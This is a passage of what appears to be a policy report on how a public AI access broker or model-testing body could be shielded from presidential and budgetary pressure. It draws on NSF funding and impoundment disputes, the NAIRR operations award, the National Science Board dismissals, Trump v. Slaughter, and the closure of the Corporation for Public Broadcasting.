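| Third year after | Nothing | $30 million | 100 |

The program commits its full $30 million every year, and by the third year it is making as many new grants as before. But in the meantime it has made about 100 fewer grants than it otherwise would have, a whole year's worth. If it had also paid off everything it owed on the running grants in the first year, that would have taken the entire $30 million, leaving nothing for new grants that year.

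NSF's graduate fellowships show the effect. Grant Witness (2026) calculated from federal spending data that NSF committed about $112,000 to each of 2,036 new fellows in 2024 and about $258,000 to each of 1,500 in 2025. The total committed to new fellows rose from $228 million to $387 million while their number fell by a quarter. Payments to universities hardly changed. Across the agency, Ross (2026) estimates in *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* that NSF spent its $8.2 billion for grants in 2025, but that the budgets of newly approved projects totaled only about $6 billion, over a quarter less than in 2024. He attributes part of the gap to NSF paying ahead on grants it had already made.

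Forward funding is a legitimate practice that NSF has long used for most of its grants, and it frees researchers from depending on the next year's vote. The damage comes from switching to it quickly without extra money to cover the transition. Congress limited the practice at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in its 2026 spending law but not at NSF, perhaps because NSF already used it so widely. The limits may not last even at NIH, because the agency's 2027 budget request proposes to commit the full cost of every new research project grant at the start, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges.

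### What the courts have left open

The events at NSF have produced few clear rulings on impoundment, partly because of limits on who can sue. A scientist whose grant is cancelled has a definite loss, but one whose proposal is still waiting has no right to a grant and would find it hard to prove that the delay was unlawful, or even that the proposal would have succeeded. NSF's lump-sum account makes impoundment harder to prove, because holding money back for a different NSF project may count as ordinary reprogramming rather than a refusal to spend.

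Cases can also end before a court decides the main question. In early 2025 OMB paused a wide range of federal grants and loans, and a district judge blocked the pause. Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington later vacated the judge's order as moot because OMB had withdrawn its memorandum. An administration can therefore freeze grants, withdraw the policy when it is losing in court, and leave no appellate precedent against the next freeze.

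The dispute over pocket rescissions is just as unsettled. The administration defends its September 2026 use of the tactic by citing President Carter, who canceled spending in a similar way in 1977. But as PBS News' *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending* (2026) points out, Carter sent his proposal to Congress well before the 45-day deadline, whereas President Trump sent his with five days left and the House out of session until after the November election. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the cancellations illegal. She added that OMB had already been withholding the money without reporting the delay to Congress, which would be a separate violation.

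The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* argues that GAO, members of both parties and the courts have all found the administration's impoundments illegal. This is fair to say of GAO, Collins and some lower courts, but it is too strong for pocket rescissions, whose legality the Supreme Court has yet to decide.

The programs canceled in September 2026 mostly served immigrants, refugees and minority groups, and NSF was not reported to be among the targets. NSF also had some protection because it has two years to commit its research money, so whatever it did not award in fiscal 2026 remains available until September 30, 2027. In the short run this kept the $1.4 billion from expiring, but it also made the slowdown easier to defend. NSF has traditionally committed its appropriation within the first year, but with a year left it can say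 that it has merely not spent the money yet. The danger will be greatest in August and September 2027, when the President could try a pocket rescission if NSF still holds a large unspent balance. A billion dollars of research money would be more than everything he canceled in 2026.

### NAIRR's pilot and its new operator

Like the testing center, NAIRR began with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required NSF to start a pilot within 90 days. NSF launched it in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. It pooled time on the agencies' supercomputers with the companies' contributions instead of buying a new national computer. The pilot served over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months, and had served about 900 after two and a half years.

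In-kind contributions give NAIRR some protection from federal budget decisions, because OMB can't apportion a chipmaker's gift of computing time and Congress can't rescind it. These contributions let the pilot start with little money of its own, and it continued after President Trump revoked the order that had created it. But the donors decide how much to give and for how long, and the publicly funded supercomputers depend on the same yearly appropriations as the rest of NSF.

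The present administration favors AI. Its AI Action Plan recommended turning the NAIRR pilot into a lasting operation, and its 2026 request for NSF included $655 million for AI, slightly more than in 2024, while cutting almost everything else. Yet the same request would have cut funding for the computing directorate, which houses NAIRR, by 65 percent. AI's popularity does not guarantee money for NAIRR, which brokers university researchers' access to AI, because NSF can spend an AI budget on many other things.

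On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had chosen it to run a permanent operations center for NAIRR with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is worth $35 million over five years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The new center will build a single national portal, coordinate the agencies and companies that supply resources, train and support users, and gradually take over the pilot's work.

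The award averages $7 million a year, less than the testing center's appropriation, and pays only for coordination. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out using the money to buy or run the hardware that researchers compute on, or to hold competitions for new resources. San Diego and Texas can therefore maintain NAIRR's staff and website for five years and still have little to offer researchers if the companies stop giving and NSF's supercomputers lose their funding.

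### What a NAIRR statute could add

The House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill for NAIRR in June 2026, but it had not become law by early December. The idea dates to at least 2023, when members of both parties first introduced the CREATE AI Act. That act would direct NSF to establish NAIRR, oversee it through a small program office and choose an outside operator by competition. NSF has since built much of this structure without the law, including a program office for NAIRR and an operator in San Diego.

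NSF's recent history gives some idea of what a statute would add. Congress created the directorate for technology and partnerships by law in 2022, while the directorate for social and behavioral sciences has no statutory charter. In its 2027 request, the administration proposed cutting the technology directorate by 43 percent and closing the social sciences directorate. There were other reasons for the difference, since this administration values technology partnerships more than sociology. Still, the difference is consistent with the law, under which a charter makes a program harder to close but does not guarantee its budget.

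The 2022 law also authorized about $81 billion for NSF over five years, but the agency's budget never grew as planned. Widder argues that such laws can even do harm, because they give the agency duties it must carry out whether or not Congress pays for them. A NAIRR statute without an appropriation could do the same, forcing NSF to cut something else in the same account to pay for it. NAIRR would be better protected if Congress also named an amount for it in the text of each year's spending law and made that money available for several years. NSF could not then quietly move the money to another project, and OMB could not withhold it without doing so openly.

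### A university or a federal office?

The San Diego award is a cooperative agreement, which is like a grant except that the agency stays closely involved in the work. NAIRR's operations could instead have gone to an office inside NSF, as model testing went to an office inside NIST. The agreement protects some things better than an office would.

The clearest gain is in keeping staff. People at the operations center work for two universities, so they do not lose their jobs when the government shrinks its workforce, as NSF's has shrunk since 2025. If federal money stops for a few months, their employers can move them to other projects and bring them back later. Much of the pilot's expertise was already outside the government. Maytal Dahan, who led work on the guide to applying for the pilot's resources, works at the Texas center and is one of the operations center's leaders. The director,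 Frank Würthwein, also runs the San Diego Supercomputer Center, and the White House can't dismiss him as it dismissed Collin Burns from the testing center.

The University of California can also sue over withheld money, whereas a federal office can't take its own department to court. The university has lawyers, other income and a reason to defend its staff. NAIRR's users may help too, because NSF requires the center to set up a forum in which researchers elect their own chair and board. This gives NAIRR an organized constituency that can lobby Congress, which few federal offices have. The choice of California and Texas gives it potential defenders in both parties.

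The funding is hardly any safer. The call for proposals makes continued funding depend on "NAIRR priorities", the availability of funds and the center's performance, which NSF will review after 24 months. Federal grant rules also allow an agency to end an award that no longer serves its priorities, if the award's terms provide for this. An administration that lost interest in NAIRR could therefore reduce the payments, decline to renew the agreement after five years, or terminate it, all without a vote in Congress. If the university sued, it might recover its costs, but probably too late to keep the service running.

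A university host also brings risks unrelated to AI. *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) reported in May 2026 that NSF was stalling grants to certain universities for unclear reasons, including Berkeley, which belongs to the same University of California system as San Diego. Harvard persuaded a court that the government had terminated its grants illegally, but only after months without the money. If the White House quarrels with the University of California over admissions or campus protests, NAIRR's operator could lose its funding even though everyone involved approves of NAIRR, a risk that a federal office would not face.

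On balance, the agreement is the better arrangement for this kind of broker, mainly because it protects the staff and their knowledge from federal layoffs. NSF could make it much stronger by committing all $35 million at the start. Judging by its call for proposals, NSF seems to intend to pay in installments. A single commitment would protect the money from rescissions and low appropriations for five years. The same kind of forward funding has deprived many young scientists of fellowships, but this sum is less than half a percent of NSF's annual budget, so it would displace few other grants. NSF could still terminate the award, but it would have to do so openly, and San Diego would have a definite decision to challenge.

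## The National Science Board and Trump v. Slaughter: fixed terms and protection from dismissal

On Friday, April 24, 2026, the White House personnel office emailed all 22 sitting members of the National Science Board, which governs NSF, to say they were "terminated, effective immediately" (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Trump fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*). The members held six-year terms that expired in different years. These staggered terms were meant to stop one government from replacing the whole board, but they did not prevent it from dismissing every member at once. Seven of the 22 were President Trump's own appointees from his first term, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Letter to President Trump on NSB Firings* (2026).

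Even when a President respects staggered terms, they only delay turnover on the board. The board has 24 appointed seats, and the President fills a third of them every two years, according to NSF. A President can therefore appoint 16 of the 24 members in a four-year term without dismissing anyone.

### Large powers on paper

Congress created the board and NSF together in 1950. Under the statute (govinfo, *Title 42*), the board "shall establish the policies of the Foundation" within the national policies set by the President and Congress. It elects its own chair, can have its own staff, may recommend candidates for NSF director, and reports to both the President and Congress on the state of American science. It also approves NSF's yearly budget submission and major new programs and awards. If a director had diverted money from NAIRR, the board would have been the natural place to object.

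By 2026 the board was using little of this power. Several members told Nature that OMB had instructed NSF's leaders not to share details of the agency's spending with them, although approving the budget was one of the board's main duties. Nature's report, which Scientific American reprinted as *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*, quotes the board's chair, Victor McCrary, making the same point. Fixed terms had kept the members on the board until April but had not given them the information they needed to do their job. Some scientists had also criticized the board for protesting too little as the administration cut back NSF, and one of the dismissed members, Marvi Matos Rodriguez, agreed.

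### Six-year terms without a removal clause

It is unclear whether the dismissals broke the law. The statute gives board members six-year terms and does not mention removing them. The House Science Committee Democrats concede this, but argue that Congress chose long, staggered terms to give the board some independence from the President. Another argument, which their letter does not make, rests on the statute's wording. The section on NSF's director sets a six-year term "unless sooner removed by the President", and the section on board members lacks those words. A court could infer that Congress meant board members to serve their full terms.

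In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court inferred protection from dismissal for a member of a commission that judged war compensation claims, although the commission's statute had no provision on removal. But that commission only decided cases. The usual rule is that whoever appoints an official may also remove them unless a statute provides otherwise. Under that rule, a fixed term sets the latest date by which an official must leave, and the President can dismiss them earlier.

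The board has no removal clause, but for 75 years Presidents had by custom let its members serve out their terms. Other bodies relied on the same custom, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. It has no removal clause either, but Presidents generally treated its members as if it did. A hostile government that breaks such a custom faces only criticism, and the dismissals drew plenty of it from scientific societies and Democrats in Congress.

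### The stated reason and the empty seats

The White House gave no reason for the firing at first. When reporters asked, it cited *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision about patent judges. According to *Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows* (Taylor, 2026), the Court held that because the Senate does not confirm patent judges, an official whom it does confirm must be able to review their decisions. The White House argued that the board had a similar problem because its members set an agency's policies without Senate confirmation.

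The argument has some basis, because Congress gave the board real authority over NSF and in 2012 dropped the requirement that the Senate confirm its members. But dismissing the members doesn't solve the problem, because the board's statute is unchanged and any new appointments would have the same defect. In *Arthrex*, the Court left the judges in their jobs and gave the head of the patent office power to review their decisions. Julia Phillips, one of the dismissed members, said the board had known about the ruling and had taken care to present its positions as recommendations to NSF. The White House promised to work with Congress on a new statute, but on May 12 the committee's Democrats were still waiting to hear from it.

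Dismissed members suspected other motives. Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist, thought the White House might have wanted to stop them from lobbying Congress against the 2027 budget cut. Roger Beachy, a biologist, suspected that it was making room for a new council of advisers. Neither offered evidence. The board had been due to meet on May 5, when members expected to release a report about the United States losing scientific ground to China.

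The seats were still empty in September, according to Widder, and later accounts mention no new appointments. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Former NSF Leaders Push Trump Administration to Restore Science Board* reports that former NSF leaders have asked the White House to seat a new board. Only Congress can abolish the board, so it still exists in law but has no members. In the meantime, NSF has chosen an operator for NAIRR and planned steep cuts to next year's grants.

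### The rule in Humphrey's Executor

Two months after the board's dismissal, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot give for-cause removal protection to officials who exercise executive power. This protection, which lets the President dismiss an official only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty, would be the obvious remedy for dismissals like the board's.

*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC's five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law that governs it allows the President to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities,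 which is not one of the permitted reasons, and Slaughter sued.

She had a precedent with almost identical facts. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, two years into a seven-year term, also without giving a permitted reason. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Court unanimously ruled for the estate.

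To do so, the Court had to distinguish *Myers v. United States*, in which it had held only nine years earlier that the President could dismiss a postmaster at will. A postmaster, it reasoned, was a purely executive officer. The FTC, as the Court then described it, investigated and reported for Congress, advised judges, and heard charges against companies. The Court called this work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and concluded that the commission exercised "no part of the executive power", so Congress could protect its members. Over the following decades, Congress created dozens of commissions with similar protections.

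### Why the Court overruled it

Chief Justice Roberts wrote for a majority of six. He began with the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in a single President. He reasoned that officials who help carry out the laws are using the President's power, so the President must be able to dismiss them. Otherwise voters could not hold the President responsible for what those officials do. Roberts argued that the First Congress reached the same conclusion when it debated removal in 1789.

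He then argued that the Court had been dismantling *Humphrey's Executor* for half a century. In 1976 it classed lawsuits to enforce federal law as executive, and in 1983 it did the same for rules that agencies write under a statute. In 1988 it acknowledged that even the FTC of 1935 had probably held some executive power. In 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the precedent to new kinds of agency. By the time of *Slaughter*, the FTC wrote binding rules, decided cases against companies in-house and sued for penalties that could reach billions of dollars. The majority found all three activities plainly executive.

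Courts are usually reluctant to overturn a precedent that people have relied on, and Slaughter argued that Congress had designed whole agencies around this one. The majority answered that Congress had no legitimate interest in keeping power that belonged to the President. It added that officials insulated from the President are still subject to politics, because they depend more on Congress. That fairly describes many commissions, though the designers of an access broker may want some dependence on Congress.

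The majority still kept the principle that a body exercising no executive power need not answer to the President, and it stated that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". It added that some offices Congress creates carry no governmental power, such as those of three congressionally chartered organizations, the Boy Scouts, a florists' society and Georgetown University. It also cited an earlier case suggesting that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" might do no more than help legislators. But it declined to define where executive power ends. Only five justices signed the passage naming the three chartered organizations, because Justice Thomas did not join it.

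### The Federal Reserve and the dissent

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) traces this exception to the Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". The First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, influenced monetary policy without being under the President's full control, and the Court regards the Reserve as their successor. An AI access broker has no such predecessor, however carefully its founding documents are drafted.

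Justice Sotomayor dissented in *Slaughter*, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. She pointed out that the Constitution has no clause on removing executive officials and that the Constitutional Convention did not debate the subject. In her reading, the founders and the lawyers of the next century held a range of views, and she considered this a poor basis for overturning a practice Congress had followed since it created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. She also predicted "chaos" in the lower courts. She asked what protects Tax Court judges, or civil servants who exercise a little executive power, if deciding cases inside the executive branch is an executive act.

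Her criticism of the Federal Reserve exception is hard to answer. The Reserve also writes rules for private banks and penalizes those that break them, and the majority never explained how closely the Reserve must resemble its predecessors to keep its protection. Still, anyone designing a broker now has to plan around the majority's view unless a later Court overrules *Slaughter*.

### Three imagined brokers

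How much protection Congress could give a broker's leaders depends mainly on what the broker does, and partly on where it sits.

| Imagined broker | Power over developers | Protected leaders inside a department | Protected leaders outside the executive branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands out donated model credits | None | Doubtful | Likely, in a private body with a charter |
| Tests models by agreement | Only what the developer has agreed to | Doubtful | Possible, if it only investigates and reports |
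| Compels developers to give access | Orders, fines or lawsuits | Almost certainly invalid | Almost certainly invalid |

If the broker were an office inside NSF that distributed donated credits to university researchers under a statute, it would be carrying out a federal program, so the President could probably dismiss its head. The office's lack of coercive power would probably not change this, because the postmaster in *Myers* had little power to coerce anyone either, and the Court still regards that job as purely executive. If the broker were instead a private nonprofit with a congressional charter that owned the credits and chose its own board, it would resemble Georgetown University, whose directors no President can dismiss. Corporations that Congress funds and whose boards the President appoints, such as the United States Institute of Peace, fall between these two cases, and litigation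 over the Institute is testing how far their independence extends.

A broker that tests models by agreement is the hardest of the three to classify. Investigating and reporting is the part of the FTC's old work closest to what survives of *Humphrey's Executor*. So if the broker tested models at Congress's request and sent its findings to Congress and the public, Congress would have a respectable argument for protecting its leaders from dismissal. The argument gets weaker with each job the broker does for the administration, such as advising agencies on what to buy or running classified tests for them. The Commerce Department's testing center does several such jobs, so its director almost certainly exercises executive power. A tester with protected leaders might have to stop working for the rest of the government and lose much of its influence on policy.

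The last broker can order a developer to hand over a model and fine it for refusing. These are the kinds of powers the FTC exercises, so under *Slaughter* the President can remove the broker's leaders at will, even before their statutory terms end.

Congress can probably give a broker either power over developers or leaders whom the President cannot dismiss, but not both. For a body that mainly publishes findings, protected leaders seem to matter more, at least while developers have their own reasons to cooperate. The Commerce Department's center has managed without any power to compel developers. This choice would look much worse if a developer had something to hide, because that developer would be the first to withdraw.

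Congress could let a protected tester decide which models it needs to see and have an official whom the President can dismiss, such as the commerce secretary, issue the orders. The findings would stay independent, but a hostile administration could decline to issue any orders.

A statute that gives a broker both the power to compel access and protection from dismissal could also backfire. When the Court strikes down a removal clause, it has generally left the rest of the statute in force, so the agency keeps its powers and the President gains control of them. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Slaughter*, doubted that Congress would have given commissions so much authority had it foreseen this. If the broker's leaders lost their protection, a future White House would gain the right to demand unreleased models from companies it disliked. Congress could reduce that risk by writing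 that the power to compel lapses if a court strikes down the leaders' protection.

### Questions the courts have left open

The most useful open question for brokers is whether Congress can still protect inferior officers, who work under a superior appointed by the President, from dismissal. The Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to limit the dismissal of certain inferior officers. Before *Slaughter*, the Court described this exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. The Congressional Research Service concludes that *Slaughter* may have called even this narrow exception into question.

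This matters for the bill that would write the testing center into law, because the commerce secretary would appoint the center's director. Courts might uphold a clause letting the secretary dismiss the director only for cause. But the director would run an office and decide what it tests and publishes, which sounds like administrative authority. Courts would be more likely to uphold the same protection for a chief scientist whose only job was to certify reports. It is also unclear whether the President could bypass the secretary and dismiss such an official directly.

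The Court also did not decide whether awarding benefits such as grants or computing time counts as executive power when it involves no command to a private party. The postmaster's case suggests that it does. Ordinary civil servants' protections rest partly on the same older decisions about inferior officers, so a broker's technical staff could eventually lose some of their job security.

### Quorums, supermajorities and Senate votes

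Congress can still make a board harder to capture without restricting dismissals. The Congressional Research Service lists several ways to do this but warns that they may leave an agency slow to act, or unable to act at all. It was writing about regulators. Companies may welcome their regulator's inability to act, but an access broker that cannot act is useless to everyone who depends on it.

A quorum rule sets how many members must be present for a board to make decisions. If a broker's five-member board needs three for a quorum and the President dismisses three members, the remaining two cannot sign an agreement or approve a report. The Senate can refuse to confirm bad replacements, but that leaves the broker unable to act, which suits a government that wants it to stop working.

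The National Science Board's own rule works a little better, because it sets the quorum at half plus one of the members in office. If the President had left four members in place, three could still have met and acted. But a President could exploit this rule by keeping four allies and dismissing everyone else.

Most commissions reserve some seats for the minority party, so a five-member board might split three to two. A supermajority rule requiring four votes would then give the minority a veto. That veto could block an attempt to turn a testing broker into a promotional office for American AI, but it could equally block a report that embarrassed either party's allies. After *Slaughter*, the President can also dismiss the minority's members and leave their seats empty, in which case the three remaining members could not reach four votes.

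Congress could reverse the rule for publication, so that finished evaluations would go out after, say, 60 days unless four of the five members voted to withhold them. If the government then emptied the board, it would lose its means of stopping a report. A compliant director could still prevent publication by leaving every report in draft, since the rule would cover only finished evaluations. But a rule about procedure is probably safer in court than a removal clause, because the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general rules for how agencies do their work. The rule would also bind whoever held the office, including a replacement the President had picked.

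Senate consent lets senators reject a nominee, and the risk of rejection may lead the President to choose a better one. Widder argues that dropping the consent requirement for the National Science Board in 2012 opened the way for the dismissals. Requiring consent would have deprived the White House of its *Arthrex* argument and given the Senate a say over any new board, but it would not have kept anyone in office. The Senate had confirmed all the FTC's commissioners, and that did not protect them from dismissal.

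NSF's director needs Senate approval, and the agency has had no confirmed director since April 2025. The President's nominee, Jim O'Neill, is an investor and former health official who would be the first director without a background in science or engineering. Quinn's *NSF May Finally Get a Director. Will Anything Change?* (2026) reported that Senator Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs the committee responsible, was undecided about him. On November 18 the committee canceled its vote. SEJ's *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (2026) attributes this to Cassidy's concern that O'Neill had not done enough "to stand up for science".

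So far the Senate has kept out a nominee whom its own majority doubted, but this has not given NSF an independent director. The acting director, Brian Stone, retires at the end of December. If O'Neill is still unconfirmed then, NSF's leaders will be "working closely with the White House" to find another acting director, according to a staff memo quoted by Zhang (2026) in *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit*. Democrats take control of Congress on January 3, which will make O'Neill's confirmation harder and a long run of acting directors more likely. Senate consent protects a broker only if the law also limits who may fill the post until a nominee is confirmed, for example to the deputy or another senior member of the broker's staff.

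### Moving the broker to Congress

Since the President's right to dismiss officials comes from executive power, Congress could put a broker in the legislative branch, alongside GAO and the Congressional Research Service. *Slaughter* does not rule this out. Legislative agencies also apportion their own appropriations, so OMB could not withhold the broker's money. By law, the President must pass these agencies' budget requests to Congress unchanged.

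Congress tried something close to this in 1972, when it passed a statute creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw OTA and appointed its director for a six-year term. No President could dismiss its leaders. OTA produced more than 700 reports, and by the end it cost about $22 million a year, a small part of Congress's spending on itself.

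Republicans won both houses in November 1994 after promising smaller government, and they wanted to begin with Congress. Critics complained that OTA's studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some conservatives also remembered its skeptical reports on President Reagan's missile defense program. Congress stopped funding the office, which closed in September 1995. It never repealed the statute that created OTA, so the office, much like the National Science Board, still exists in law but has nobody working there.

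Moving a broker to Congress therefore protects it from the President but exposes it to changes in the congressional majority. Congress had both created and funded OTA, and a single election was enough to end its support. OTA's bipartisan board could not prevent this. OTA worked mostly for committee chairs, who in the House had been Democrats for 40 years, so many members of the new majority had little reason to value it.

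GAO has lasted since 1921, partly because both parties use it to investigate administrations they oppose. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the President cannot dismiss him. GAO now does technology assessments, and an access broker would probably be safer as a unit there than as a small office with its own budget line. Anyone trying to cut the unit would have to oppose a much larger agency that many members of Congress need.

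A broker in GAO could sign voluntary agreements with developers, test their models and publish the results. It could not force them to take part, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that officials under Congress's control may not execute the laws. A congressional committee could subpoena a developer on the broker's behalf, but only if the committee's majority agreed. Developers might also hesitate to give unreleased models to an office that answers to 535 members of Congress. Many of the government's specialists in cyberattacks and biological weapons work for executive agencies, which a hostile President could order not to help.

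## The Corporation for Public Broadcasting: money voted two years ahead

The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) was a private nonprofit, outside both the executive branch and Congress, that passed federal money on to more than 1,500 local radio and television stations. Congress voted its funding two years ahead so that politicians could not use the yearly budget to influence programs. In March 2025 CPB had money promised through September 2027, but by the end of February 2026 it no longer existed.

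### Why Congress chose a private corporation

In 1965 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, set up a commission on noncommercial television. The commission recommended creating a private nonprofit to support programs and funding it with a tax on television sales, so that the money would not depend on a yearly vote. Congress accepted the nonprofit and rejected the tax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2025). CPB therefore began on annual appropriations.

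Legislators worried that federal money would turn stations into outlets for views the government favored. The 1967 statute, now in the U.S. Code, provides that the corporation "will not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government" and gives "maximum protection from extraneous interference and control" as a reason for creating it. The President appointed its nine directors with the Senate's consent, for six-year terms, and no more than five could belong to one party. The corporation could not own a station or make a program. Under a later formula, it had to pass on 89 percent of its appropriation to stations and producers.

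The clause on political interference, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Federal interference or control*, gives limited protection. It provides that nothing in the public broadcasting law authorizes a federal official to exercise "direction, supervision, or control" over the corporation or those it funds. Read literally, it denies officials a power but sets no penalty for those who interfere anyway, although judges have treated it as a ban. It also restrains only officials, not Congress, which expressly kept the right to repeal or amend CPB's charter at any time.

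### How the two-year advance worked

In 1975 President Ford's administration proposed appropriating CPB's money five years at a time, and congressional leaders settled on two. A House committee argued that multiyear funding would reduce both the risk and the appearance of political control. It also suited television production, since a series can take years to plan and make.

Congress voted the money two years ahead by custom. According to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), the appropriations committees objected to putting the money in the 1975 law, so they agreed instead to include it in each year's spending bill. Congress voted $535 million for fiscal 2026 in March 2024, and a similar amount for fiscal 2027 in March 2025. The money went into a Treasury fund and had no expiry date, so a pocket rescission could not have made it lapse. But the Treasury paid it out one fiscal year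 at a time, so CPB never held money for future years.

For decades, voting the money two years ahead was enough to protect CPB. President George W. Bush asked Congress to cancel part of CPB's money in five successive budgets, and President Trump proposed ending its funding in every budget of his first term, but Congress kept paying what it had already voted.

### What the President tried alone

On April 28, 2025, the White House personnel office emailed three of CPB's directors to say they were dismissed. Four of the nine seats were already vacant, so this would have left two directors. CPB sued the next day, arguing that the President could not remove directors of a private corporation. While the case was pending, CPB changed its bylaws so that nobody could remove a director unless two-thirds of the other directors agreed.

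In June a federal judge, Randolph Moss, declined to block the dismissals. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting v. Trump*, he found that CPB had not shown it would probably win, and that replacements would need Senate confirmation, which would take longer than the case. CPB still called the decision a victory in *Court Recognizes CPB's Independence; Board Members Remain* (2025), because the judge had accepted that Congress meant to keep the President from controlling the corporation. The three directors stayed on the board under the new bylaws, and in July the administration sued to remove them. CPB closed before its own case was resolved.

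On May 1 the President signed Executive Order 14290, which told CPB and every federal agency to stop funding National Public Radio (NPR) and the Public Broadcasting Service (PBS), the two national networks, because he considered their news coverage biased. It also told CPB to stop local stations from using CPB grants to pay the networks for membership or programs. CPB replied that it was not a federal agency and did not have to follow the President's orders.

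The next day, the Education Department ended a grant that had awarded $78 million to CPB and PBS for children's programs, and PBS lost 22 employees as a result. CPB's advance appropriation did not protect money it received through a federal department. An access broker that supplements its budget with agency contracts would have the same weakness.

CPB's board may also have given way a little to pressure from the government, which its private charter could not prevent. In September 2025 CPB decided to give $57.9 million for the public radio satellite system to a new organization, although NPR had run the system for decades and had expected the money. NPR asked the court to intervene. Moss thought NPR had made "a very substantial showing" that CPB wanted to display some compliance with the President's order. CPB denied this, then settled in November by agreeing to pay NPR over $35 million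 and declaring the order unconstitutional.

In March 2026, Judge Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *NPR v. Trump* (2026) that the instruction to federal agencies violated the First Amendment because it punished two private organizations for their views. The same argument could help a private AI broker, or the researchers it serves, if a President cut off their grants over a critical report. It would not help a federal testing office, since the government may decide what its own offices say. The ruling also did not restore the money Congress had taken away eight months earlier.

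### Canceling the money with a simple majority

The President's rescission request, dated June 3, 2025 in the resulting law, included all of CPB's money for fiscal 2026 and 2027, about $1.07 billion. The House passed the rescission bill on June 12 by 214 votes to 212. If one supporter had switched sides, the bill would have failed on a tie. The Senate passed an amended version by 51 to 48 on July 17, the House accepted the changes, and the President signed the bill on July 24.

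The bill did not need the 60 votes usually required to end debate in the Senate, because the Impoundment Control Act limits debate on a rescission bill and all its amendments to ten hours, divided equally between the two parties' leaders. Senators must then vote.

The appropriations committee can't block the bill by refusing to act on it, either. If the committee has not reported the bill within 25 days, supporters can move to bring it to the floor after one hour of debate, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. But Congress can use this procedure for only 45 days after the President's message, and only for cuts the President has proposed, though it can drop items from the list. *The Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (Saturno, 2025) notes that Congress also often cancels money on its own initiative, but it usually does so in ordinary spending bills, which a minority of senators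 can block.

CPB's supporters had needed 60 Senate votes for the spending law that provided the money, but its opponents needed only 51 to take it back. Even a simple majority can be hard to get. In 2018 President Trump sent Congress a rescission request under the same act, and the Senate refused by two votes to take up the bill, although his party held the majority.

In 2025 the senators who doubted the bill won some changes. The U.S. Congress' *Rescissions Act of 2025* (2025) exempts programs against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria from its cuts to global health, but CPB got no comparable exemption. The administration's budget had proposed leaving CPB $30 million for an orderly closure, but the act canceled the full amount for both years.

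### Closing the corporation

When the President signed the law, CPB still had its money for fiscal 2025, which ran for another 68 days, until September 30. It might have tried to stay open if Congress had seemed likely to fund it for 2026. But on July 31 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill that left out its funding, and the next day CPB announced that it would close, as Poynter's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting to close after Congress pulls funding* (2025) reported.

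CPB's directors voted unanimously on December 10 to dissolve the corporation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2026), though they could have kept it as a shell for a friendlier Congress to revive. They announced the vote in January. MPR News' *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence* (2026) reports that the corporation's leaders presented this as a way to protect the integrity of public media. They had some reason to worry, because a shell would have kept the corporation's name and legal role, and the President would have gone on nominating its directors.

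Reviving CPB would be slow. The 1967 act is still law, but if a future Congress wanted CPB back, someone would have to incorporate it again and appoint a board. The Congressional Research Service estimates that restoring its functions could take a year or more.

### What happened to the stations

Most stations could continue because they had other income. In fiscal 2024, CPB's station grants made up on average 10.6 percent of a public television station's revenue and 6 percent of a radio station's. Some stations relied on CPB much more. Lakeland PBS, which serves rural northern Minnesota, got about 37 percent of its budget from CPB, and the advocacy group Free Press, in *The End of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting Must Be the Start* (2026), reports that some stations got more than 50 percent.

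The loss also reached the national networks. Dues from member stations supplied 61 percent of PBS's budget, and Lakeland had paid all of its dues out of CPB grants. In August 2025 PBS cut its budget by 21 percent. NPR's chief executive said that month that 78 member stations were at immediate risk of closing, though she expected many to adapt. Listeners gave record amounts, and several foundations organized a joint effort to support the weakest stations.

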